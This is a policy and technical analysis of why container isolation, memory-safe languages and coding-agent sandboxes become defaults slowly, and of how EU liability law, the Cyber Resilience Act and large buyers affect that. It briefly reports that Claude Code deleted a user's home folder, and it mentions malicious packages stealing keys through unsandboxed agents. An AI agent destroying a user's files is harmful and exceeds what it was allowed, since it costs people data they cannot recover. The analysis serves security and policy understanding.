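Contributors first proposed user namespaces for Kubernetes about ten years before the feature became stable in April 2026. Storage caused much of the delay. Each time a container with a new user ID mapping started, Kubernetes had to change the owner of every file on the disks attached to it, which could take a very long time on a large disk. Since Linux 5.12, the kernel can translate the owners when it attaches the disk, without altering the files, and this takes the same time regardless of how many files there are.

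Each type of file system then had to add support. According to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, clusters need Linux 6.3 in practice, because Kubernetes keeps passwords and other secrets on a temporary file system that gained support in that version. NFS, a common way to share files between servers, still lacked support when Kubernetes (2025) listed the requirements.

An operator can now turn the feature on without changing the image, by adding one line, `hostUsers: false`, to the settings of a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers. Most of the problems that made the feature disruptive in 2016 have been solved, at least on recent systems, yet a pod without that line still runs in the old way. Compatibility can explain why the setting was optional at first better than why it still is.

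Kubernetes' use of "by default" makes progress look faster than it is. Version 1.33 enabled user namespaces by default in April 2025, but this only meant that pods could request them without further set-up. In September 2026, Kubernetes enabled rootless support by default in the same sense, and its announcement says that nothing changes for existing clusters (Kubernetes, 2026). An administrator still has to create the user namespace and start the Kubernetes components inside it.

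Rootless mode has more lasting drawbacks. Docker's *Troubleshooting* explains that the usual rootless network software is slower than the kernel's, that containers cannot use low-numbered ports without extra configuration, and that networks spanning several machines don't work. AppArmor, another Linux protection, is unavailable in this mode. Ubuntu 24.04's AppArmor restriction, which can stop Codex's sandbox from starting, also blocks rootless Docker, so users have to add an exception to one protection to use the other.

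### The 2019 runc flaw

Most container systems, including Docker, start containers with a program called runc. In February 2019 its maintainers disclosed CVE-2019-5736, a flaw that let a malicious container overwrite the copy of runc on the host. The next time the host used runc, it ran the attacker's code as root. An attack could begin when someone started a container from a malicious image, or ran a command inside a container that an attacker already controlled. On a server shared by several teams or customers, one malicious container could expose all the others.

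Docker's default filter did not stop this attack, which relied on opening, writing and running files. Ordinary programs do these things constantly, so the filter could not block them without breaking those programs.

User namespaces would have stopped the attack if the administrator had mapped the container's root to an unprivileged account, because that account could not change runc, which belonged to the host's root. Running the container's program as an ordinary user would have blocked it for the same reason, provided the attacker had no other way to become root inside the container. Docker users had both options at the time. Kubernetes did not offer user namespaces for individual pods until 2022, so its users depended mainly on images that ran as a non-root user.

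Rootless mode, which Docker had not yet released, would have limited the damage. An ordinary user cannot overwrite a system-owned copy of runc. Docker's rootless installer can put runc in the user's own folder, where a container might be able to replace it, but the attacker's code would then run with that user's access, not as root.

Administrators who had turned on a suitable option were safe before the patch existed, and everyone else had to update each server before an attacker reached it. Kubernetes lists five later flaws of this kind in container software, from 2022 to 2026. They could give attackers control of the host or access to parts of it, but rootless operation would confine the damage to one user's account. Kubernetes (2025) also published demonstrations of user namespaces mitigating two flaws, from 2022 and 2024. Neither setting helps much against flaws in the kernel itself.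 For those, Kubernetes recommends adding a seccomp filter.

### Cloud providers and strangers' code

Google and Amazon accepted the overhead of stronger isolation to run customers' programs on shared machines. Google uses gVisor in services such as Cloud Run. Amazon's Lambda originally gave each customer separate virtual machines because Amazon did not trust containers alone to keep customers apart. Amazon then built Firecracker so that many customers could share a server without sharing a kernel. Firecracker can start a microVM in about an eighth of a second, with roughly five megabytes of extra memory.

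A customer who escaped from a sandbox in these services could reach the provider's machines and other customers' data. The provider would have to repair the damage and might lose customers who had no connection to the attacker. A cloud provider therefore bears far more of the total loss than the developer in the earlier calculation, and it can spread the engineering cost over millions of programs. It also makes the decision once for all its customers, so none of them has to find a setting.

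gVisor is optional on Google's managed Kubernetes service. Customers there usually run their own programs on virtual machines assigned to them, so a program that escapes its container mostly threatens that customer's own data. Google has the technology and expertise to require gVisor there too, but makes it compulsory only where one customer's program could harm another's.

This supports the view that companies adopt isolation when they would bear the losses from a breach, though cloud providers had another advantage. A Lambda customer supplies code that has to follow Amazon's rules from the start. Docker's users had already set up images, disks and networks in their own ways, and any new restriction had to work with those setups.

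### How far the comparison extends to coding agents

The makers of coding agents have acted much as Docker did. Codex, Cursor and Zed turned on the limits that don't disrupt most work but left credential files readable. Docker turned on the filter that broke nothing but left user namespaces optional, for users willing to rearrange their storage. In both cases, users had to set up for themselves the protection that would have stopped a serious attack, whether the theft of a key or the overwriting of runc.

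Optional settings should be easier to adopt on servers than on laptops, because many clusters have specialist administrators who can try a change on a test system, apply it to a few servers and watch the logs. If strong settings stayed off for years even there, developers working alone are unlikely to do better at setting up a list of credential files to block.

A server's workload is also more predictable than a coding agent's. Kubernetes' seccomp tutorial runs a small web program, records its system calls and then uses a filter that allows only a few dozen. That program will do much the same thing each time it runs. A coding agent may run a compiler and later a database tool, so a developer can't learn everything it needs from one trial. The agent needs either looser rules or a way to request more access, which Codex and Cursor provide.

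That need for exceptions also makes a default easier to change. Kubernetes maintainers feared that an upgrade would stop a production service with nobody watching. When a sandbox blocks an agent's command, the developer is often present, and the agent can report the failure or ask to run the command outside the sandbox. The block interrupts work and perhaps causes an hour of confusion, as users of Cursor's forum found, but it seldom causes an outage. The strongest reason for leaving a protection off in Kubernetes therefore applies only weakly to Claude Code or Gemini CLI, at least in sessions with a user present.

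Container settings mainly keep a program from taking over the machine it runs on, but a coding agent without a sandbox already has the developer's files and keys. Rootless operation can address this if the agent has its own account on the computer, with a test cluster inside it, as Kubernetes' September announcement suggests. The agent then has no automatic access to the developer's private files, though somebody has to create the account, move the project into it and supply the tools and logins.

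## Memory-safe languages, where adoption began with new code

Memory-safe languages, which prevent a large class of security flaws, have existed for decades, but the makers of operating systems and browsers kept writing in C and C++, which don't prevent them. Android's developers eventually started using memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code alone. Memory-safety flaws in Android then fell by more than 80% in five years.

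### Reading past the end of a buffer

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data. Suppose a C program keeps an eight-character user name in an eight-byte buffer, and a password is stored right after it. Someone requests the first 24 characters of the name. If the programmer forgot to check that number against the buffer's size, the program sends back the name followed by 16 bytes of other data, including the password. Writing past the end of a buffer is more dangerous, because an attacker may be able to overwrite data that controls what the program does next.

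Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python, Go and Rust check each buffer access against the buffer's size and stop with an error if it is out of range. They also prevent "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory after handing it back. Java, Python and Go use a garbage collector, which frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it. Rust's compiler instead gives each value one owner, frees the memory when that owner goes out of use, and rejects code that could refer to the value afterward.

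The developers of Bun, the program that runs Claude Code, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. On macOS and Linux, they used a mode that removes bounds checks. When they moved Bun to Rust in 2026, they carried over a mistake that went one place past the end of a list. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Rust version stopped with an error instead of writing there.

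Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory-safety errors, and the Chromium browser project soon reported the same share for its serious flaws. Those figures are out of date, at least for Android, but Google (2024) still called 70% the industry norm.

### Why C and C++ lasted so long

The amount of existing code was the largest obstacle. Google (2025) puts its C++ at roughly a billion lines, maintained by tens of thousands of developers. According to Android's documentation, rewriting all of the platform's memory-unsafe code, which then made up over 70% of the total, "isn't feasible" (Android Open Source Project). A rewrite also stops other work. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no new features or security fixes in the meantime, and says the team would never have done it.

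For a long time, performance ruled out memory-safe languages for some software. A garbage collector uses extra memory and can pause a program at awkward moments, which is a problem in device drivers and operating system kernels. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, largely removed this objection because it runs about as fast as C and C++. But developers had to learn its ownership rules, and *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes the steep learning curve as a significant barrier to adoption.

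New code also has to call old libraries. Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with memory, so the programmer puts the call in a block marked `unsafe` and takes responsibility for its safety. *Asterinas* (2025) found that much of the Rust in the Linux kernel is unsafe code for dealing with the kernel's C interfaces. In one case, the Rust and C code had conflicting rules about which should release a lock, and developers on neither side were willing or able to fix the resulting flaw. Rust still makes up only 0.39% of the Linux source code, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

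Software makers paid to write patches, but their users bore most of the harm from attacks. Users were exposed to flaws nobody had reported and, until they installed each update, to flaws attackers already knew about. Google says Android changed its approach around 2019 because managing memory-safety flaws was becoming more expensive and complicated. In the earlier game between vendors, this corresponds to a rise in the maker's own cost k. Government pressure came later. In June 2024, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said more than half of critical open-source projects still used memory-unsafe languages (Cybersecurity Dive).

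### The fall in Android's memory-safety flaws

Memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) still cites that figure, and Google does not appear to have published a newer one. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports an unusually long list of fixes but doesn't say how many involved memory safety.

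A share can fall because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year, 84% fewer than in 2019. These counts and the percentages imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114. If memory-safety flaws had stayed at 223, that rise would have lowered their share only to 66%.

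Android's developers achieved this by increasingly writing new code in Rust, Java or Kotlin, not by replacing the old code. Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024. In the first three quarters of 2025, Rust slightly overtook C++ in the number of lines Google itself added to the platform, after subtracting deleted lines.

Google also made its remaining C and C++ code safer during these years, and it thinks this may be why the results were better than its simulation had predicted. The change of language therefore doesn't explain the whole decline.

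### Why changing only new code works

Most memory-safety flaws are in code that somebody wrote or changed recently. As code ages, people find and fix its flaws, so fewer remain. Google describes this as exponential decay:

n(t) = n₀ × e^(−t/λ)

Here n₀ is the number of flaws in a piece of code when it is new, n(t) is the number left after t years, and λ is the average time a flaw survives. If λ is about 2.5 years, the average for Android and Chromium, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A wider study of open-source software implies a slower decline, with new code having 3.4 times as many.

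Suppose a project adds 400 memory-safety flaws a year and each survives for 2.5 years on average. The total settles at 400 × 2.5, or 1,000. If the developers rewrite all the code more than five years old, they remove only about 135 flaws and keep adding new ones at the same rate. If they instead write all new code in a memory-safe language and don't rewrite the old code, the total falls from 1,000 to about 135 after five years.

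Real projects change more gradually. Google simulated a project that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, the number of flaws fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

The decay depends on people continuing to look for flaws, and on old flaws being about as hard to find as before. AI may have made them easier to find. In early 2026, Chrome's security team used Gemini to search the browser's code and found a way out of its sandbox that had gone unnoticed for more than 13 years, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google does not say that this was a memory error, and one old bug doesn't disprove a pattern based on thousands. But attackers can also use AI to search old code, so waiting for its flaws to disappear is riskier than it was in 2019.

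### How far to trust the comparison between Rust and C++

Google's figures favor Rust on development speed as well as security.

| Measure in Android | Rust | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws per million lines | 0.2 | About 1,000 |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About a quarter of the C++ rate | Baseline |
| Time in code review | About 25% less than C++ | Baseline |
| Revisions for a change of similar size | About 20% fewer than C++ | Baseline |

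The flaw density for Rust comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, so it is imprecise. Much of the Rust code is also recent, so people may not have found all its flaws yet. The C and C++ figure is historical and covers different components, some of which may do riskier work. But these problems are too small to explain the whole gap. If Android's developers had found only one in ten of the flaws in their Rust code, the true density would be 2 flaws per million lines, still 500 times lower than for C and C++.

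The one Rust flaw, which Google fixed before release, was a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, would have made the flaw impossible to exploit anyway. Scudo puts inaccessible pages of memory around large allocations, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently overwriting other data.

Memory-safe languages reduce memory errors but don't eliminate them. *RustGo* (2026) reports that memory bugs made up 22% of 581 vulnerabilities recorded in Rust software between 2016 and 2023, and that all of those memory bugs came from incorrect use of unsafe code. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports memory bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. Code without any unsafe blocks could trigger some of them. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

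The productivity figures are harder to interpret because nobody assigned the work at random. Vander Stoep rules out some explanations by comparing changes of similar size by Android platform developers, many of whom use both languages. But developers may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to old ones that other code depends on, where mistakes are more likely and reviews take longer. Developers who learned Rust early may also be more skilled or more enthusiastic. Vander Stoep attributes much of the improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024 to growing expertise in Rust, which suggests that a team new to the language should expect smaller gains.

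Developers who had learned Rust would have little reason to resist it, even if it only matched C++ on speed. Codex, Cursor and Zed similarly presented their sandboxes as a way for developers to answer fewer approval prompts.

### Adding bounds checks to C++

A company with a billion lines of C++ can make some of it safer without rewriting it in another language. C++ programs normally use a standard library for common structures such as lists, and a hardened version of that library checks that each access stays within the structure's size. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes turning on these checks in Chrome in 2022 and then by default across the servers that run Search, Gmail and YouTube.

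The checks slowed Google's services by an average of 0.30%, down from 0.35% before engineers removed one redundant check. Compilers also remove many checks that they can prove unnecessary. The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some over ten years old, and fixing them reduced crashes from invalid memory access by 30%. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own security staff tried to break into its systems.

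Google's engineers first turned the checks on in tests and fixed hundreds of bugs. They ran the hardened library in pre-production systems next, then extended it to live services over several months. A few components were opted out, and some reviewed, performance-critical code still uses unchecked access.

A central team could do this because Google builds its services from one shared codebase. The team could test the affected programs, watch for crashes and repair the shared library, while most developers only had to fix bugs that the checks revealed. Kubernetes maintainers, by contrast, could not test the private programs that a default filter might break. Google also both paid for the extra computing power and benefited from fewer crashes and break-ins, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of teams to pay for someone else's benefit.

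An overhead of 0.30% equals 86 seconds in an eight-hour day, not much less than the two minutes a day assumed earlier for a developer's sandbox. But Google's overhead was spread thinly across its servers, where users were unlikely to notice it. A sandbox may cause a developer no delay for two weeks and then take 20 minutes to sort out when a test fails.

These checks are a partial substitute for a safe language. They cover access outside a buffer, which accounted for 40% of the memory-safety exploits Google tracked over a decade, but they don't prevent use-after-free errors. Code that uses raw pointers instead of the library's structures also needs separate work. Still, Google got a large benefit from the checks in old code without waiting for a rewrite.

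### Rewrites that coding agents have made affordable

One reason to leave old code alone was the expense of replacing it, which has fallen sharply in 2026. Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to move Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Bun had a test suite with around a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The developers later found and fixed 19 faults that the move had introduced. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026), took the project as a sign that programming languages no longer lock a product in as they used to.

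Google has also used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that decodes GIF images, in Rust (Google's *Scaling Memory Safety*). According to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*), Google compared the two versions on more than 30 million real images and then 200 million automatically generated tests. The tests revealed an out-of-bounds write in the C version. By the time an outside researcher reported the flaw, Google's live systems were already using the Rust version, which was unaffected. Engineers still had to correct the AI's handling of the boundary between Rust and C.

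After the change, Google removed the sandboxes around image decoding, and its slowest requests became faster. A language that prevents a fault can remove the need for a sandbox to contain it. But the sandbox also provided a second barrier, and the CrabbyAVIF flaw shows why one is useful even for Rust.

Memory-safe code can still do harm. Ubuntu replaced its basic file commands with Rust versions, and an audit found 113 issues in them, none of which were memory-safety bugs. One issue let `rm`, the delete command, bypass the guard against erasing the whole file system, a kind of error that Rust's compiler does not check for.

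### What carries over to coding agents

Memory safety gives coding agents limited protection. If an agent written in Rust runs a malicious installation script without a sandbox, the script can still read the developer's keys. OpenAI rewrote Codex CLI in Rust, and GitHub moved more than 800,000 lines of Copilot's runtime to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says GitHub's project would have been too expensive before agents. Memory safety was not the main gain in either case, because both products had used TypeScript, which is already memory-safe. Techzine lists easier installation and better sandboxing among OpenAI's reasons.

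Vendors of coding agents can't blame old code as much as Android's developers could. Most of their products are less than four years old, so they could have built in isolation from the first release. But the package managers and test suites their agents run are much older, and were designed on the assumption that a program would have the user's full access. A sandbox conflicts with that assumption, much as Rust code can conflict with the rules of a C library it calls.

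Android's developers made it easier for new code to work with old libraries. Google built tools for connecting Rust and C++ and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for the same purpose. Cursor's list of approved package registries and Claude Code's placeholder credentials similarly let old tools work in a sandbox without all the access they used to have.

Changing only what is new works less well for security settings than for memory safety. Memory flaws in old code become rarer as people fix them, but an old permission doesn't become less dangerous with age. The Nx attackers got in through a permission setting that GitHub had already changed for new repositories. If a vendor turned on its sandbox only for new users, existing users would remain exposed until they turned it on themselves.

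Vendors of coding agents can use an update to change the default for existing users within days, without replacing any of their code, because an agent starts a new session each time someone opens it. Anthropic did this when it moved users to auto mode. Android, by contrast, needed years because its safety depended on people writing millions of lines of code.

Android's developers also made the decision for phone owners, who never had to learn what Rust was or keep it working. The write limits in Codex's sandbox come close to this, since most users get them without doing anything. With Claude Code, by contrast, each developer has to write the list of credential files and update it when they install another cloud tool. If 100,000 developers each spent half a day setting up isolation, they would use 50,000 working days, or about 217 years of work. A vendor could assign 20 engineers to the problem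 for a year and use less than a tenth of that time.

A vendor can't make every choice in advance, because developers' projects differ more than phones do. It can't know, for example, which internal database a company's tests need. But almost every machine with AWS credentials stores them in `~/.aws`, and OpenClaw's sandbox already blocks that folder.

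## Liability, regulation and the demands of large buyers

Vendors would have more reason to isolate by default if they had to pay for more of the harm. Licenses and contracts currently leave users to bear most of it. A revised European liability law will start to change this in December 2026, though mainly for private individuals. From December 2027, a second European law will require products to come with protective settings on by default. The American government has mostly relied on voluntary promises, so more of the pressure is left to large customers.

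### Who pays now

OpenAI and Google publish Codex CLI and Gemini CLI under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. The license provides the software "as is", without warranties, and makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use. Contributors are not liable for losses such as computer failure unless the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing.

Paid plans come with separate contracts. Software contracts usually disclaim warranties as well and cap what the vendor owes, often at roughly what the customer paid over a recent period. If a developer pays $200 a month and the cap is 12 months' fees, the vendor would owe at most $2,400 of the $20,000 loss assumed earlier.

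Warnings also shift responsibility to users. Anthropic labels bypass mode "Isolated containers and VMs only", and Claude Code asks users to accept responsibility before they first use it. If someone runs bypass mode on an ordinary laptop and loses files, Anthropic can say the user knew and accepted the risk. The prompt to trust a project folder has a similar effect. It blocks hooks until the developer agrees, but a developer who clicks "yes" has usually not read them.

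These warnings give vendors only limited protection. A contract binds only the people who accept it, so it does not bind the customers of a developer's employer if an agent leaks their data. Those customers would probably sue the employer, which could then recover little from the vendor because of the liability cap. A warning also carries less weight when the vendor knows that people ignore it. So many Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode that Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that it could not foresee people using the mode on ordinary laptops.

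### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A product must have "a secure by default configuration" and let the user restore it, "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Under the same conditions, products must also protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, limit the ways an attacker can get in, and reduce the impact of incidents.

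Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €250 million. A fine that large might push a vendor's incident costs above the threshold at which it prefers to isolate. Manufacturers must also put their risk assessment in writing, and the authorities can demand to see it, so a vendor that leaves its sandbox off would need to give a written reason.

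The Act covers software that users install, which includes Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Software that runs remotely usually falls outside the Act, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidance. An exception is remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the installed product needs to work. The vendor's own model, which a local agent calls over the internet, seems to fit this exception. An agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, as Replit's did, probably does not count as an installed product.

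The Act covers open-source software only if somebody supplies it commercially, which can include giving it away to earn money from another service. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are free but bring users to paid models, so the Act probably covers both. It does not cover a sandbox that a hobbyist gives away, even if the project's website has a donation link.

Foundations and companies that give lasting support to free projects meant for commercial use count as "open-source software stewards" and have lighter duties. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help develop, but they cannot be fined under the Act.

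### The reporting duty since September 2026

One reporting duty already applies, including to products that were on the market before it began. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has affected it. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for an incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

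The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's reporting platform opened the day the duty began, according to the unofficial guide *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026).

If the tampered Amazon Q extension had appeared after that date, AWS would probably have had to report it. An attacker had put malicious code into a product, and the Cyber Resilience Act counts an incident as severe if it could lead to such code running, even if the code fails. The reporting duty applies less clearly when an ordinary malicious package steals a key through an agent with no sandbox, because the agent worked as designed and its vendor may see no flaw to report.

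For that reason, developers probably won't learn from the reports how often agents cause harm. ENISA must write a technical report on trends every two years, but the Act does not require it to include a rate of harm per product.

Two other pieces of EU legislation relate to the Cyber Resilience Act, but neither appears to change its secure-by-default rule. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let companies report incidents under several EU laws through a single entry point (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). Governments were still negotiating it in June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency Note*, 2026). A separate law on AI aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, and that provision has been in force since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity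 requirement*).

### Whether an optional sandbox would be enough

Neither the Act nor the official guidance specifies what a secure default is for a coding agent, so any answer is an interpretation. In *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), European Commission staff explain that the default depends on the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use and the manufacturer's risk assessment. Their examples include a cryptography library that ships with outdated algorithms disabled and a microcontroller whose network interfaces stay off until the company building it into a device needs them. The FAQs do not represent the Commission's official position.

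Anthropic would have a reasonable case for leaving Claude Code's sandbox off. The Act does not name any technique, and auto mode is already a protective default that blocks most dangerous commands. Coding also requires broad access to the machine, and Orrick explains that when a requirement is incompatible with a product's nature, the manufacturer can document the problem and reduce the risk in other ways.

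It is hard to argue incompatibility, however, when Codex, Cursor and Zed do the same work in a sandbox by default and Claude Code already includes one. Installing packages is also part of a coding agent's intended use, and automated review can let a malicious package through. Orrick adds that manufacturers may not use cost, commercial strategy or their own risk tolerance to decide how much risk is acceptable. A vendor therefore could not defend a weak default by saying that users annoyed by a stricter one would switch to a rival.

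An agent that relied on approval prompts alone would probably be the hardest to defend under the Act, since the testers in Anthropic's own study refused so few dangerous commands. Automated review without a sandbox could go either way. Products that isolate by default might also have trouble, because they let sandboxed commands read credential files that a vendor could block in advance. The Act may therefore push vendors to restrict such reads, the protection that competition has weakened most.

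A manufacturer and a business customer may agree on a less secure default only for a tailor-made product, so vendors cannot avoid the rule by writing an exception into every business contract. European Commission staff say, for example, that customer-management software sold to many companies does not qualify, even if the maker adjusts it slightly for each buyer. A company's administrator could presumably still turn the sandbox off after installing the product.

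A product already on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the main requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. Ordinary new versions of software do not count as new products. But agents are updated almost every week, so an update will probably soon change an agent's purpose or risk enough to count as a substantial modification.

Even then, according to Orrick, the manufacturer does not have to make an entire older product comply. A vendor might argue that only the new feature must comply and that the old default can stay. An authority could reply that a feature that lets the agent do more also makes the agent riskier to run without a sandbox.

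Technical standards could eventually make the answer clearer, because a product that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, no such standard had been recognized by 27 July 2026. Until one is, each vendor has to make its own case that its product complies.

### What the revised liability law covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer by showing that its product was defective and caused their loss, without having to prove negligence. The directive replaces a 1985 law and extends to software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament, and EU countries must write it into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists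 stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered, so a remotely run agent outside the Cyber Resilience Act could still fall under this law.

A vendor cannot exclude this liability by contract, so "as is" terms do not protect it against a valid claim. Warnings still matter, because a court may reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault. Someone who ran bypass mode on a laptop despite the warning might receive less, or nothing.

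Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work, even if the person also uses it privately.

| Loss after a defective agent misbehaves | Can the person or company claim under the directive? |
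|---|---|
| It deletes a private person's family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free of charge |
| It deletes a freelancer's files for a client | No, because the data are for work |
| It deletes a notebook kept for both work and private life | No, because the data are partly for work |
| It leaks a key, and the thief runs up a cloud bill | Not for the bill alone, which is a purely financial loss |
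| It leaks a company's source code | No, because a company cannot claim |

These limits exclude most of what a coding agent handles at work. The companies whose private repositories became public after the Nx attack would have had no claim of this kind. They could still sue under a contract or national negligence law, but a liability cap in the contract might apply.

The Reddit user whose home folder Claude Code deleted would have a better case if the deletion happened in the EU under the new law. The loss of private documents would count as damage, and the user could not recover them. The user would still have to prove that the agent was defective. In deciding that, a court considers how people can be expected to use the product and which safety rules apply to it, including cybersecurity rules. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply, a missing secure default could therefore support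 a private claim as well as lead to a fine.

### Voluntary promises in the United States

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, uses its Secure by Design campaign to ask software makers to build in protection instead of leaving it to customers. Companies that sign its *Secure by Design Pledge* promise to work in good faith toward a set of security goals over the following year. The pledge is not legally binding, and a company that makes no measurable progress is only encouraged to tell CISA why.

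The two officials who led CISA's Secure by Design campaign announced their resignations in April 2025. TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) reports that companies had been urging CISA to scale the campaign back. Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, said the approach would "evolve" but that the agency remained committed to its principles, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The pledge survived, and CISA listed 367 signers by June 2026, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security company Bright Defense.

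American advice on memory safety is also voluntary. In 2024, CISA and the FBI urged makers of existing products written in memory-unsafe languages to publish a memory-safety plan by 1 January 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has cited insecure defaults in such a case. In a 2016 complaint against the router maker ASUS, it objected that the default settings of a file-sharing feature gave anyone on the internet access to a customer's storage device. ASUS settled and agreed to independent security audits for 20 years. Its routers were household products whose buyers could not be expected to know the risk. The vendor of a coding agent could argue that its users are professionals and that its documentation describes the sandbox, although hobbyists use these agents too.

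### How employers and other large buyers change settings

An employer has a stronger reason than its developers to turn on a sandbox. In the earlier example, an incident caused $2 million of harm in total. If the employer bears half of that, a sandbox saves it an expected 0.01 × 0.6 × $1 million, or $6,000 a year for each developer, against $767 of lost working time. The employer can also require the sandbox through managed settings, which an administrator sets centrally and users cannot override.

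Anthropic gave large customers more time than individual subscribers when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It announced the change on 7 August 2026, one week before it took effect for individual subscribers. Enterprise customers kept the old default so that their administrators could review the new one, and Anthropic expected to switch them within about a month. On 22 October, as it prepared to extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps, Anthropic was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before switching their organizations. Its December documentation no longer includes an exception for Enterprise customers.

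Administrators could use the delay to decide for everyone in the company. The managed setting `defaultMode` sets the mode in which sessions start, and another, `disableAutoMode`, removes auto mode. Garner Health used managed settings to introduce auto mode before Anthropic required any change.

Anthropic does not report whether customers asked for the delay, so the case is evidence of how it treats large buyers but not of how hard they bargained. The delay also applied only to auto mode, which determines who approves a command. The sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, is a separate setting, and an administrator who spent those weeks reviewing auto mode might still have left it off.

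Before signing a contract, large buyers can ask for more security than the law requires. The Cyber Resilience Act prevents EU countries from adding their own security requirements for the general sale of products it covers, but it lets any buyer, public or private, set stricter conditions for its own purchases. A country could not require every agent on sale to have a sandbox, but its ministries could refuse to buy agents that lack one. Public buyers must also consider whether a product complies with the Act.

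Such a review works only if it covers the product as shipped. A buyer can ask whether the sandbox is on after a fresh installation, whether the agent keeps running when the sandbox fails to start, and which credential files a command can read. Bright Defense suggests checking CISA's list of signers, which may be a useful start, but a buyer cannot answer any of those questions from a signature.

If enough large customers want the same protection, a vendor may find it simpler to turn it on for everyone. But managed settings let the vendor satisfy those customers without changing the default for everyone else. Cursor does this with its limit on reading files outside the project, which Enterprise administrators can require for their teams. The customers with the most bargaining power then have little reason to keep pressing for a better default.

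Insurers could influence companies that have no security team. After heavy losses to ransomware, many cyber insurers began asking applicants whether they used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multifactor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

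An insurer could ask about coding agents in the same way, but without incident rates it would have trouble setting a price. A yes-or-no question about sandboxes would also be risky to answer, because a company might sincerely believe that its developers use Claude Code's sandbox when the sandbox has failed to start on some of their machines. To answer with confidence, the company would have to check its laptops, and doing so may improve security more than the insurance policy would.

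### Whether rules come too early or burden small projects

Coding agents have changed so quickly that detailed rules are risky. A law written in early 2025 might well have required a person to approve every command, since that was Claude Code's main protection at the time. Vendors would then have had to keep a safeguard that later performed far worse than automated review in Anthropic's test. A law that required a specific kind of sandbox could also go out of date or block a better design.

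The Cyber Resilience Act mostly avoids this problem by stating goals instead of techniques, but a vendor then cannot know in advance whether an optional sandbox is enough. Recognized standards would reduce this uncertainty but could bring the problem back, since companies may follow an old standard to be safe even when they know a better method. The standards are voluntary, so a vendor can use another method if it documents how that method meets the requirements.

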